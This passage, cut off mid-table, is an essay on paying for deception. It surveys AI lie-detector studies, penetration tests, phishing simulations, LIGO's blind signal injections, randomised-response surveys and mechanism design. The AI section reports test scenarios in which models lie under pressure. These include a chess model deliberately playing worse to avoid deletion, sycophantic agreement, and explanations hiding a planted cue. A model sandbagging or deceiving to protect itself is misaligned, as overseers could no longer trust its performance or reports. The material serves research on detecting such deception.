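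Smith and colleagues asked several models whether prompts like these were likely to come up in real use, and the newer and larger models mostly found them implausible. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini often named a researcher in AI or AI safety. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the model suspicious. Polygraph volunteers also know that they are in an experiment, but researchers can be sure of that, whereas they can't be sure whether a model suspects a test.

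Some false answers look more like attempts to follow awkward instructions than lies. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question, says that the right answer would help him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to thwart the user's plan. A model trying to fool him would presumably have left out the explanation.

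The third obstacle is that an instruction may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. By contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped the characters it played in MASK once told that it could stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, an answer key that marks "I am Qwen" as a lie is wrong.

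An observer can often work out what a person or animal believes from what it wants and what it does. A dog that wants food and goes to the cupboard probably believes there is food there. With a language model, the observer is uncertain about what it wants as well as what it believes, and a model that only converses takes no actions to compare with its words.

Smith and colleagues assess five ways around these obstacles, and think that all of them may help but that none is enough:

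- **Look for known falsehoods.** A detector could aim to catch any statement that the model believes false, whatever its purpose. Examples are easier to produce, but researchers still need to know what the model believes and to decide whether fiction counts.
- **Read the model's reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a written plan to deceive settles the label. But the answer key will then list any deception without a written plan as honest, and the detector may learn only to recognise written plans.
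- **Train a belief into the model.** Researchers can train a model on documents that treat some claim as true, and then get it to deny the claim. This doesn't always implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible, so they still have to find out what the model believes.
- **Study deception in ordinary tasks.** A model that uses tools or writes software takes actions, and these can contradict what it says. But there are also more innocent explanations to rule out. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models did not deceive strategically in such settings at all.
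- **Hope that detectors generalise.** A detector trained on simple lies might also catch strategic ones. Without confident examples of strategic deception, nobody can check whether it does.

Like polygraph field studies, the fourth option uses real lies, but the researcher has to work out afterwards which statements were lies. Smith and colleagues still count it among the more promising directions and don't think the obstacles are insurmountable.

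### Familiar lies and new ones

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on the AI company Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to label lies more accurately and then tested whether detectors could handle unfamiliar kinds of lie. They first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. Then they asked again under pressure, for example in a role that gave it a reason to say something else. If the new answer contradicted the old one, they marked it as a candidate lie. Another model, GPT-5, reviewed the candidates with access to the full records, which changed about a quarter of the labels.

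The researchers used 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. In most settings, they didn't order the model to lie but gave it a reason to. In one, a chess program is told that its developers will delete it if its rating rises above 1,200, and it picks the worse of two moves. In another, a few examples teach the model that a star marks the correct answer. It then chooses a starred wrong answer and gives an explanation that doesn't mention the star. In a third, a user states a mistaken opinion and the model agrees, even though it stated a different belief earlier.

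Some of the debate scenarios contained explicit orders to lie. These were very effective, but Hopkins and colleagues note that a monitor with access to the instructions could trivially spot them.

The main detectors were language models from the Gemma 3 family that read a conversation and answered whether it contained a lie. The researchers trained them on half of the lie types, using about 5,000 examples at a time, and tested them on both halves. On the types used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model the same question. If the scores for lies and for truths formed bell curves of equal width, the trained detectors would classify about 88 per cent of familiar lies and truths correctly, but only 64 to 68 per cent of new ones.

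Training on one kind of lie helped detectors catch another kind more when the two settings looked alike. Training on cases where models denied that they could make pictures out of text characters helped detectors catch deliberately bad chess, which also involves a claimed inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Adding more types of lie to the training data made no difference to how well detectors caught new types, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. The detectors had apparently learned what each setting looked like and very little about lying in general.

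Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, a model that followed the star may have no access to the reason for its choice, so its false explanation conceals nothing. Second, some of the lies may be reflexes. Third, the pressure may have changed the model's beliefs, which would make the answer key wrong. Smith and colleagues had described the last two as obstacles.

GPT-5's labels, which serve as the answer key, look unreliable in places. The researchers compared them with a person's labels on about ten examples of each kind. The two agreed on all the cases of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but on only six in ten of the games. The detectors were trained on the same labels, so a score of 0.95 on familiar lies doesn't show that the labels were right. If GPT-5 consistently mislabelled some kind of conversation, a detector could score well by making the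 same mistakes.

A general lie detector for language models may still be possible despite these results. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with no special training when the researchers simply asked it about the conversations, though the answer key was no more certain there. The researchers also tried training larger models, including this one, but the results were inconclusive. Their findings about trained detectors therefore rest on one family of models and one method of training. Within those limits, the attempt to teach a detector about lies in general from a limited stock of examples failed, and the same problem could affect anyone who buys test lies from a few volunteers.

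### What an ordered lie can certify

Suppose the agent's volunteer tells a thousand lies on instruction, and the detector flags 900 of them. The agent has learned that the detector catches about 90 per cent of this volunteer's instructed lies, but not whether the detector responds to the lying or to the instruction. If the agent thought these two explanations equally likely beforehand, and both predicted about 900 flags, it should still think them equally likely. Another thousand instructed lies would not help, just as true statements could not show whether the agent's original detector worked.

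A poor result would not be conclusive either, because a polygraph that misses a relaxed student might still catch a frightened spy if fear strengthens the reaction it measures.

The agent should therefore pay for lies that resemble the ones it expects to hear. Its sellers will say that faulty machines are sound, and they will do it for money. The agent could give volunteers machines whose condition it has already recorded, pay them a commission on any it agrees to buy in the test, and let them decide what to say. It can still use its records to identify the lies as reliably as before, and the volunteers who lie will do so for the same reason as the sellers. Because the volunteers will lie mainly about faulty machines, the agent must also hide the machines from the detector and whoever runs it.

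This arrangement gives the volunteers a reason to deceive the agent by paying them when they succeed. Paying them a flat fee to follow a script would remove that incentive and so satisfy the strict reading more easily, but the agent would learn less about whether its detector works on sellers.

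## Secret tests of one's own defences

An agent that pays for test lies can stop them from doing harm, because it knows when the test is happening and doesn't act on what the volunteer says. A commenter under *Adversarial Priors*, the LessWrong post that made the claim, gave an example in which the payer lacks that protection. Organisations hire penetration testers to try to get past their security and find the weak points before a criminal does. A tester may pose as authorised staff, and the test works only if somebody might believe him.

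The commenter argued that a rational and fully informed client would still pay for this, and might keep some of the false beliefs permanently. For example, the testers don't have to give their real names when they report back, and the client might not ask because it is more concerned about how strangers can get into the building.

eva_ replied that this isn't lying. The client knows that penetration testers exist and has hired them, so they are a permitted part of a cooperative system, which a real con artist is not.

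### Permission and belief

A client who gives permission for a test is not wronged by the tester, but the tester can still deceive her. Suppose a director hires a tester to come once in the next month, on a day of his choosing, and then works at the front desk herself. A thousand visitors arrive that month. When a man says he has come to service the lifts, and nothing about him looks odd, she should be 99.9 per cent sure that he is an engineer, and she lets him in. If he is the tester, he has deliberately given her a false belief, even though she knew that a tester would come that month.

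Usually the director signs the contract and a receptionist meets the visitor. If the organisation is a collection of separate agents, you could say that nobody has paid to be deceived, because the director isn't fooled and the receptionist isn't paying. But if it is a single agent that includes them both, it has paid for a deception and part of it now believes something false.

eva_'s reply is better as a defence of the strict reading. The tester has a reason to deceive the receptionist, but hardly at the client's expense, because he hands back whatever he gets hold of, along with a report on how he got it. The client loses his fee and some of its staff's time, and it agreed to both.

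### How an authorised test works

Someone with the authority to permit the test agrees with the testers on what they may try, what is off limits, whom to call if something goes wrong and how they will report their findings. Few other people know, since a guard who expects an inspection will behave better than usual. The test normally ends with that report, and often someone also explains the test to the people it fooled.

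Employers run a similar test by email on thousands of people at once. Phishing emails trick the reader into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In a simulated phishing test, the employer sends its staff harmless imitations and records who clicks. Those who click usually see a page of advice.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes who knew about the phishing tests at UCSD Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation. Its security, legal and research-compliance teams approved the work. Employees knew that tests took place but not when, and had been told that the results would not affect their jobs. Technicians had to exempt the test messages from the email filters. In two of the months they got a setting wrong, and the filters quarantined nearly all of the messages meant for one group.

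Tests are hard to keep secret among thousands of colleagues. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long programme of more than 13,000 test emails. The organisers randomly divided staff into 30 groups, which made people in the same department less likely to warn one another, and varied the time of month they sent the emails.

Employees usually get notice of such tests, which is weaker than consent. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied a financial technology firm where new staff learn when they join that the tests are a condition of employment. The researchers and managers ruled out especially upsetting messages, such as a fake family emergency. Grotius held that someone who expressly consents to hear untruths is not being lied to, but an employee who can refuse only by giving up the job has given rather weak consent.

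Some of the people fooled never find out. UCSD Health gave a comparison group no training, and anyone in it who clicked a test link saw an ordinary error page. The hospital held no debriefing, so some of them may still think the link to the new holiday policy was broken.

### Better behaviour or better information?

The evidence that these tests make staff more careful is poor. A trial published by Ho and colleagues in 2025 tested 19,789 hospital employees over eight months. The hospital randomly assigned each person to an untrained group or to one of four kinds of training, which appeared when the person clicked on a test message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained one. The choice of message made far more difference. 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8 per cent for one about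 holiday policy.

Few employees read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive session were about 19 per cent less likely to fail a later test than those who were offered one but didn't finish it, though people who finish these sessions may be more careful to begin with.

In an earlier trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun tested more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. The training that followed a click sometimes left people more likely to fall for the next message. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training helped, but attributed the benefit to the regular reminder that phishing exists rather than to the training material, which employees rarely read.

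Rozema and Davis gave 12,049 employees one of two kinds of training, then sent a test message to them and to 462 untrained employees. The trained employees clicked 10.5 per cent of the time and the untrained ones 9.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the untrained group was so small, the margin of error on that difference is almost 3 points either way, so the trial can't rule out a benefit as small as the one at UCSD Health.

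Repeated tests may even embolden some people. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 rounds of tests on 19,341 university employees. Someone who clicked in one round had a 20 per cent chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9 per cent for someone who hadn't. They attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people, but estimate that the click and the advice page together raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The upper figure would account for about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups. The effect largely disappeared when the page dealt with the emotions and mental shortcuts that the email exploited, or urged people to report suspicious messages.

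The tests have been more useful as a source of information, particularly about the training. Unannounced tests on people doing their jobs showed that employees close the training page within seconds. Laboratory studies had mostly found that training worked, but their volunteers knew they were in a study and paid attention to the training, for 15 minutes in one case. An employer that learns that its staff skip the training can spend the money on something else. Lain and colleagues found that warnings attached to suspicious emails worked well, and that reports from staff were a quick way to detect new attacks. In Rozema and Davis's trial, 17 of the test messages drew both clicks and reports, and nine of those were reported before anyone clicked.

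The tests also show whether the problem is confined to a gullible few. At UCSD Health, 56 per cent of employees clicked at least once. Across all the messages the average click rate was 12.7 per cent, and each person received about seven and a half. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, the share who clicked at least once would have been about

1 − (1 − 0.127)^7.5 = 0.64.

The real figure is not far below that, so the clicks were only somewhat concentrated among the same people. Retraining or dismissing everyone who failed a single test would miss most of the people who would click in future.

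An employer gets this information only if it can trust whoever runs the tests, so the strict reading is partly right here. A firm that sells both the training and the tests gains if click rates fall. It could start with the message about holiday policy, end with the one about passwords, and report a 94 per cent drop in clicks even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues point out that in earlier studies without an untrained group, clicks could have fallen because staff were better trained or because the messages were weaker. The employer can pay for lies to its staff quite safely, but it shouldn't let the seller both choose the messages and mark the results.

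### A planted discovery

Scientists searching for gravitational waves once arranged to be deceived, and the deception took up six months of their work. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space, produced for example when two black holes merge. Detectors such as LIGO in the United States and Virgo in Italy look for them by using lasers to measure minute changes in the distance between hanging mirrors. In 2010, nobody had detected one directly.

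Engineers test such a detector by pushing one of its mirrors the way a passing wave would appear to move it. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, call this a hardware injection. Engineers normally mark the time in the data so that the analysts know the signal is artificial. This checks the instruments and the software, but nobody will argue about whether to announce a signal labelled as a test. To find out how hundreds of scientists would handle a possible discovery, the organisers needed a signal that might be real. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes an earlier round of secret injections meant to test "decision processes" as well as analysis.

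In autumn 2009, the LIGO and Virgo collaborations agreed to let a small team secretly add signals to their data. Members knew only that the number would be small and might be zero. Two members, Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, describe what followed in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. About five people knew the secret, and they kept it from much of the senior management. The team left evidence of the added signals in data channels that everyone else had promised not to open.

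At 2.40 one morning in September 2010, an automatic alert woke Kanner. The data showed a loud "chirp", the rising signal that two merging objects should produce. After half an hour on a call, he and eight colleagues decided that the signal looked valid and directed robotic telescopes to search for its source.

According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the scientists calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They found no instrument fault that could explain the signal, though a colleague might have planted it. They then wrote a paper announcing the evidence for a detection. On 14 March 2011, about 300 of them met in California, another 100 joined by video, and they voted unanimously that the case was good enough to publish. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory,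 then opened a sealed envelope and told them that the signal was a fake.

The test also revealed mistakes by the people who set it. They had used old software with two errors. An outdated model made a black hole and a neutron star look like two black holes, and the other error put the source in the wrong part of the sky. Because of these errors, the analysts got several facts wrong about a signal that really was in the data. Once they allowed for the errors, their methods gave the right answers.

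An earlier secret test, in 2007, had lost much of its value because the secret came out too soon. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that the planted signal fell in a period when ground vibrations were disturbing one of the detectors. A quality filter removed that stretch of data, so the signal was missing from the main list of candidates. The organisers revealed the details before the analysts had looked through the removed data, so everyone knew the signal was fake by the time anyone followed it up.

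### Why the members agreed

Kanner and Weinstein say the collaborations didn't want to decide what counted as proof in the excitement of a possible discovery, with careers and reputations at stake. Earlier gravitational-wave experiments had suffered from overstated claims. LIGO had also seen how badly a late argument about procedure could go. *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (Weinstein, 2017), a talk on how the project guards against bias, describes a candidate signal from 2003 that turned out to be the noise of a propeller plane whose pilot was lost. The talk calls the argument over whether to leave the signal out of the published calculations a "religious war".

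The possibility of a fake also gave people a reason to question their prejudices. A scientist who thought the detectors were too weak to find anything might otherwise have dismissed a loud signal as a malfunction, but now he had to consider that colleagues might have planted it to see whether he would do that. An enthusiast who wanted the signal to be real had to consider that she might be about to announce a fake to 400 people.

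Hundreds of people worked on the event, outside astronomers gave it telescope time, and Kanner and Weinstein recall swinging between exhilaration and exhaustion. But some of the work had lasting value, including better methods for measuring the masses of merging objects. The main benefit came in September 2015, when the upgraded LIGO detectors picked up a real signal. The collaborations reused the checklist and adapted the review committee from 2010, and Kanner and Weinstein remember those first days as surprisingly calm.

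That is the judgement of two participants, and nobody can say how the real discovery would have gone without the rehearsal. Even after the 2010 test, some members wanted to wait for a second signal before announcing the first. But the members had agreed on a standard of evidence for the first time, and they were able to use it.

### Arranging to be fooled

The LIGO members and the director both accepted a known chance of being fooled at an unknown time. An ideal agent can accept this chance without being misled on average, because it allows for the fakes when it sets its probabilities. The more fakes there are, though, the less reason it has to respond to any one event.

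Let r be the chance that a real signal arrives during a run and f the chance that the team plants one, and suppose that both never happen in the same run. When a signal appears, the chance that it is real is

r ÷ (r + f).

With r = 0.02 and f = 0.5, this is about 0.04. Suppose a full analysis costs 10 and is worth 400 if the signal is real. The agent then expects a benefit of about 15, so it does the analysis even though the signal is probably fake. If f rises above 0.78, the expected benefit falls below 10, and the agent will do the analysis only if it cares about the test result for its own sake. In the talk, Weinstein jokes about the temptation to assume that the event is fake and get some sleep.

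The same reasoning may explain the emboldened clickers in Hydari and colleagues' study. Someone who has clicked on several suspicious links, and was only shown a page of advice each time, has some reason to think that suspicious links are harmless.

Secret tests also lose their purpose when real signals are common enough to provide the practice. LIGO detected one clear signal in September 2015, a probable one in October and another clear one in December. Biwer and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIGO had made no secret injections during that observing run and had no plans for more. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (2026) lists no simulated mergers in the observing data of its latest release. The only artificial signals in the data imitate 18 spinning neutron stars, and the details of these signals are public.

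A single agent has more trouble arranging such a test, because it can't plant a signal and later be surprised by it. It could write a program that inserts a fake on one day in a hundred, chosen at random, and records the date in a sealed file, much as the assistant kept the answer key in the lie-detector test. But when an alert comes, the agent will be tempted to open the file. Looking would save it the work of analysing a fake, but it wouldn't learn how it would have behaved. An ideal agent will look if it values that saving more than the test at that moment, so it should put the file out of its own reach beforehand.

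An organisation can solve this by telling only a few members about the fake and testing the others, who could look it up only by breaking a promise. But the organisation then has to trust a few people who know how to deceive everyone else. Their word also becomes less useful as evidence, because colleagues learn nothing from a denial that a member of the secret team would make whether or not he had planted a signal.

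The real signal arrived on 14 September 2015, four days before the planned start of the observing run, when no secret team was active. Mike Landry, who had been on the 2010 team, told his colleagues that it wasn't a fake. If the signal had come a few days later, he might have been sworn to secrecy. His colleagues doubted him and asked to see the channel in which a secret team would have left its record. He had no secret to protect, so they could look, and they found nothing. They then checked dozens of other channels in case a disgruntled colleague or former employee had planted a signal without permission.

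## Surveys that tell some people to answer falsely

Surveys about drugs, fraud or tax often go wrong because people with something to hide lie. The commenter who brought up penetration testers also pointed to randomised response surveys, in which some respondents, picked at random, must give a set answer whether or not it is true. The commenter argued that a rational researcher would pay for this, because the figure for the group would be accurate even though the researcher would have false beliefs about individuals that nobody would ever correct.

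### Warner's spinner

Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), proposed the method. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of people, s, have a trait they would rather not admit to. Each respondent spins a spinner where the interviewer can't see it. It points to "has the trait" with probability p and to "lacks the trait" otherwise, and the respondent says only whether it points to the group he belongs to. The chance of a "yes" is then

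sp + (1 − s)(1 − p).

If p is 0.75 and 35 per cent of people say "yes", then 0.35 = 0.25 + 0.5s, so the estimated share of the group with the trait, s, is 0.2. One person's "yes" proves little, because a quarter of the people without the trait also say "yes". The survey would be an ordinary one if p were 1, and the answers would carry no information if p were 0.5.

Nobody who follows these instructions says anything false. But Warner also describes a version in which the spinner points to "true" or "false", and the respondent makes a true or false statement about his group to match. The statistics are the same for both versions. Warner notes that people who tell the truth 20 per cent of the time are as informative as people who tell it 80 per cent of the time, as the machine buyer found with its reporters.

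### Two coins

A simpler version needs only two coins, which the respondent tosses in private. Two heads mean "say yes", two tails mean "say no", and one of each means "answer truthfully". If 200 people in 1,000 have the trait, the expected answers are:

| Coins | 200 people with the trait | 800 people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 50 say "yes" | 200 say "yes", falsely |
| Two tails | 50 say "no", falsely | 200 say "no" |
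| One of each | 100 say "yes" | 400 say "no" |

The researcher sees 350 people say "yes" and works backwards from

0.35 = 0.25 + 0.5 × share,

which again gives 20 per cent. Bogomolny, in *How to Ask an Embarrassing Question*, gets the same formula from a version in which the first coin decides whether to answer the question or report the second coin.

To get the estimate, the researcher subtracts 0.25 from the share of "yes" answers and doubles the result, which also doubles any sampling error. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is

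2 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 1,000) = 0.030.

If the same 1,000 people had answered a direct question truthfully, the standard error would have been √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000) = 0.013. To match that precision with coin flips, the researcher would need about 5,700 respondents. At a dollar per respondent, protecting their privacy would cost an extra $4,700.

Using the coins is worthwhile only if enough people would lie in reply to a direct question. Suppose a share d of the people with the trait would deny it and nobody would falsely admit to it. The direct estimate is then too low by 0.2d on average. Warner compares methods by their mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of this bias. The coins give a smaller error if d is above about 0.14 with 1,000 respondents, or above about 0.04 with 10,000, because a larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not of lying. Both figures assume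 that everyone answers as the coins direct.

### What the researcher believes

A woman without the trait tosses two heads and says "yes". A researcher who took her at her word would be wrong about her, and about 249 other people in the table. But one who knows the design puts the probability that she has the trait at

150 ÷ 350 = 0.43,

and so still thinks it likelier that she lacks it. If she had said "no", he would have put it at 50 ÷ 650, or about 0.08.

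Her answer has moved him from 0.2 to 0.43, which is further from the truth. But any honest evidence can do that by bad luck, and 43 per cent of all the people he puts at 0.43 do have the trait. So the commenter is wrong to say that the researcher must hold false beliefs about individuals.

The probability can be much higher if the trait is common. A "yes" triples the odds that the speaker has the trait, so if 90 per cent of people have it, the researcher's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.96. If a respondent without the trait says "yes", he becomes nearly certain of something false about her. But he was already 90 per cent sure before she spoke, and she said "yes" because of how her coins landed, not to convince him. The penetration tester at the front desk, by contrast, wanted the director to believe he was an engineer.

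### An agreed meaning

eva_'s reply to this example was that both sides know what an answer means. "Yes" means "either this is true of me or both my coins came up heads", and "no" means "either it isn't true of me or both came up tails". Everyone who follows the instructions says something true in this sense, including the 250 people whose answers sound false. They know that it is true, so they haven't lied.

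This seems right, because if an agreement can turn silence into a lie, it can presumably also turn a false-sounding "yes" into a truth. But the defence doesn't cover everyone who has permission to say false things. It relies on the survey respondent and the researcher both understanding the answer in the same special sense. The volunteer who earned a bonus for each lie that got past the detector also had permission, but she wanted the agent to take her words in their ordinary sense.

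Warner's first version, which used a spinner, gives another reason not to worry about the false answers. When p is 0.75, someone with the trait says "yes" three times in four and someone without it one time in four, as with the two coins. The researcher could therefore switch to the spinner and learn just as much without anyone saying anything false. The false-sounding answers are a by-product of using the coins to produce the randomness he is paying for.

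If those answers still count as false statements, a researcher who pays people to take part violates the loose reading and may well benefit from doing so. The strict reading is unaffected, because participants paid a flat fee earn nothing extra by deceiving the researcher.

### People who won't say "yes"

The agreement works only if respondents trust it, and many apparently don't. *Validity of Forced Responses in a Randomized Response Model* (Edgell, Himmelfarb and Duchan, 1982) tested whether people would give the answer chance dictated. A sizeable share refused when the answer was embarrassing enough. *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique* (Holbrook and Krosnick, 2010) reports that on a question about homosexual experiences, about 25 per cent said "no" when they should have said "yes".

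Refusal on that scale would ruin the two-coin survey. If a quarter of the people with two heads say "no", the share of "yes" answers falls to

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2875,

and the estimate falls from 20 per cent to 7.5. A direct question would do better on average unless more than five-eighths of the people with the trait denied it. If the true share were below 12.5 per cent, the estimate would be negative.

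A model in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2013) helps explain the refusals. A respondent gains λ by answering truthfully and loses ξ times the probability that the interviewer then gives to his having the trait. In the two-coin survey, saying "yes" rather than "no" raises that probability by about 0.35. When the coin flips call for a truthful answer, a person with the trait will therefore admit to it if λ is at least 0.35ξ. In a direct survey where the interviewer believed every answer, λ would have to be at least ξ, which is almost three times as large.

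An innocent person who tosses two heads has no such reason to cooperate. "Yes" makes him look worse and "no" is true, so his only reason to say "yes" is the instruction. Blume and colleagues define truthfulness relative to the randomly chosen question, as in Warner's first version, where the innocent person's "yes" is a true answer. People who dislike lying may therefore follow the spinner more willingly than the coins, although the two are statistically identical.

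In their laboratory experiment, Blume and colleagues found that randomisation made people with the embarrassing trait answer truthfully more often. But contrary to the model's prediction, the answers carried less information than answers to a direct question. The added noise made each truthful answer less informative, and the increase in honesty didn't make up for it.

People also resist denying something they are proud of. In an internet survey, Holbrook and Krosnick asked about 2,000 Americans to toss a coin, click "no" if it came up tails, and otherwise say truthfully whether they had voted. The coin alone should have made about half of them click "no", but more than half clicked "yes", which gave an estimated turnout of 102 per cent. A telephone survey that used a coin toss to choose between two questions gave an estimate of 111.6 per cent.

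Confusion doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the most educated respondents gave the least plausible results. Estimated turnout among college graduates was 130 per cent, compared with 79 per cent when the researchers asked directly. If 79 per cent voted and only voters disobeyed, about two-thirds of the voters who should have clicked "no" clicked "yes".

In several of the nine experiments in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018), randomised response produced lower estimates than direct questions, and some were negative. John and colleagues attribute this to respondents' fear that the researcher will mistake an innocent answer for an admission. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers merely presented it that way. A small change to the method, meant to calm this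 fear, also helped.

### Checking answers against the record

Researchers have usually judged these surveys by whether they find more of an embarrassing trait than direct questions do. That is reasonable if people only hide the trait, but a method that makes people without the trait appear to admit to it will also pass. To tell the difference, researchers need to know from another source who has the trait.

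For *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning*, van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues arranged interviews in 1995 with Dutch benefit claimants whom the authorities had already caught hiding income. The respondents didn't know that the researchers would learn this, and the interviewers didn't know whom the authorities had caught.

One group threw two dice. A total of 2, 3 or 4 meant "say yes", 11 or 12 meant "say no", and anything else meant "answer truthfully". Another group drew a card from each of two stacks, the first with 80 per cent red cards and the second with 20 per cent. They named the colour of the card from the first stack if their true answer was "yes", and from the second if it was "no". Nobody in this group had to say "yes", whether true or false.

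| Method | Respondents | Estimated share admitting the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 105 | 49% |
| Dice | 96 | 43% |
| Direct question from an interviewer | 99 | 25% |
| Questions on a computer | 47 | 19% |

Both random methods did significantly better than the direct question. The gap between cards and dice could be due to chance, so it only weakly supports the idea that people prefer a method without false answers. Even with the cards, about half of the group's fraud stayed hidden. Van der Heijden and colleagues suggest that some people didn't think they had committed fraud, and that others feared the consequences even though their cases were closed.

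They then tried the cards in a general survey. When interviewers asked directly, 16 per cent of people said they had a personal loan of more than 1,000 guilders. The estimate from the cards was 30 per cent, which matched the figure from the Dutch credit register.

In a German study, however, randomised response got no more admissions than direct questions did. *Asking Sensitive Questions* (Wolter and Preisendörfer, 2013) used 552 interviews with people convicted of minor offences. Interviewers' experience helped with direct questions but seemed to hurt with randomised ones.

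Everyone in the Dutch and German samples was guilty, so neither study could detect false admissions. Höglinger and Jann were able to do so in *More is not always better* (2018). They paid people $1 each to take an online survey, plus $2 for winning a dice game, and analysed data from 6,152 of them. In one game, players privately predicted a die roll and then said whether they had been right. Only one in six should have won, so the researchers could work out that about 25 per cent cheated. In the other, players won by rolling a six, and the computer's record of each roll showed that about 5 per cent cheated.

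Players then answered a survey about whether they had reported honestly. In the prediction game, only about 10 per cent of cheaters admitted cheating when asked directly. A version in which chance dictated some of the answers did no better. It also gave negative estimates of cheating among honest players, because some of them said "no" when told to say "yes".

The crosswise method did better with cheaters. It pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether your mother's birthday is in January or February, and asks only whether your two answers are the same or different. Like Warner's first spinner, it doesn't ask anyone for a false answer. It identified about 28 per cent of cheaters in the prediction game, but also 10.7 per cent of honest players as cheaters. Since three-quarters of players were honest, slightly more than half of its apparent confessions were false:

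0.25 × 0.28 + 0.75 × 0.107 = 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.15.

Its estimate of 15 per cent was closer to the true 25 per cent than any other method's, but largely because it counted some honest players as cheats. In the game with recorded rolls, it misclassified 11.9 per cent of honest players and overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points. None of the three randomised methods classified people more accurately overall than the direct question did.

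Höglinger and Jann suspect that some players were confused. Someone who picks "same" or "different" at random counts as half a cheater in the formula, so random answers from about a fifth of honest players would be enough to explain the false admissions. *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) defends the crosswise method against the claim that random answers account for its high estimates.

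Randomisation may also protect people who want to lie. About 70 per cent of cheaters in the recorded game confessed when asked directly, probably because they guessed that the researchers could check. Fewer confessed under the randomised methods, though that difference could be due to chance. Höglinger and Jann suggest that some cheaters used the randomisation as cover to deny what they would otherwise have admitted.

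An ideal agent could correct for people who ignore the instructions if it knew how common they were. If it knew that a quarter of the people with two heads would say "no", it would subtract 0.1875 instead of 0.25 and recover the 20 per cent. But the rate of refusal depends on the question and the people, and the agent can't work it out from the answers alone. It can correct for the false answers that the instructions require because it knows how many to expect.

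## Contracts whose best terms reward a false report

A payer can sometimes correct even for lies that nobody asked for, if it knows when people will tell them. Economists have formalized this idea as the revelation principle, a theorem that whatever a payer can achieve with rules under which people lie, it can also achieve with rules under which they tell the truth. The theorem is the strongest formal support for the claim that an ideal agent never pays people to lie to it.

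### Building the lie into the rules

Suppose two collectors want the same painting. Each knows what it is worth to him, and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The auction house asks both what the painting is worth to them, sells it to whoever names the higher figure and charges him that figure. An honest winner would pay everything the painting was worth to him and gain nothing, so both collectors understate. If the other names half his true value, a collector who values the painting at v and names b wins with probability b/500 and then gains v − b. His expected gain is

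b(v − b) ÷ 500,

which is greatest when b is v/2, so he names half his value too.

The auction house could instead promise to charge the winner half the amount he states. Both collectors can then tell the truth, and the same one wins at the same price.

The general proof works in the same way. Call what a person privately knows, such as his value for the painting, his type. Under the old rules, a person of type t sends the message m(t), and the payer responds to each message m with an outcome g(m). The new rules ask for the type itself and respond with

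g*(t) = g(m(t)).

Under the new rules, someone of type t who claims to be type u gets g(m(u)). He could have had that under the old rules by sending m(u), but he preferred to send m(t), so he has no reason to lie.

The principle shows that a payer never needs lies, but it doesn't rule out paying for them. The auction house earns the same from both auctions, so an ideal agent could run either.

The proof also assumes that people are free to claim to be any type, that lying costs nothing, and that the payer can commit to its rules. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) includes the first condition in its statement of the principle. *The revelation principle fails when the format of each agent's strategy is an action* (2020) lists costly lying, imperfect commitment, and competition between several rule-makers among the known exceptions.

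### An employer that rewards exaggeration

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, study cases in which some lies are impossible because the messages a person can send depend on the truth about him. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, goes through their main example, which has three types and can also describe hiring.

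An employer has equal numbers of unqualified, qualified and outstanding applicants, all of whom want the job. Each applicant can exaggerate by one level but not by two.

| Applicant | Can claim to be | Worth to the employer if hired |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | unqualified or qualified | −100 |
| Qualified | qualified or outstanding | 100 |
| Outstanding | outstanding | 100 |

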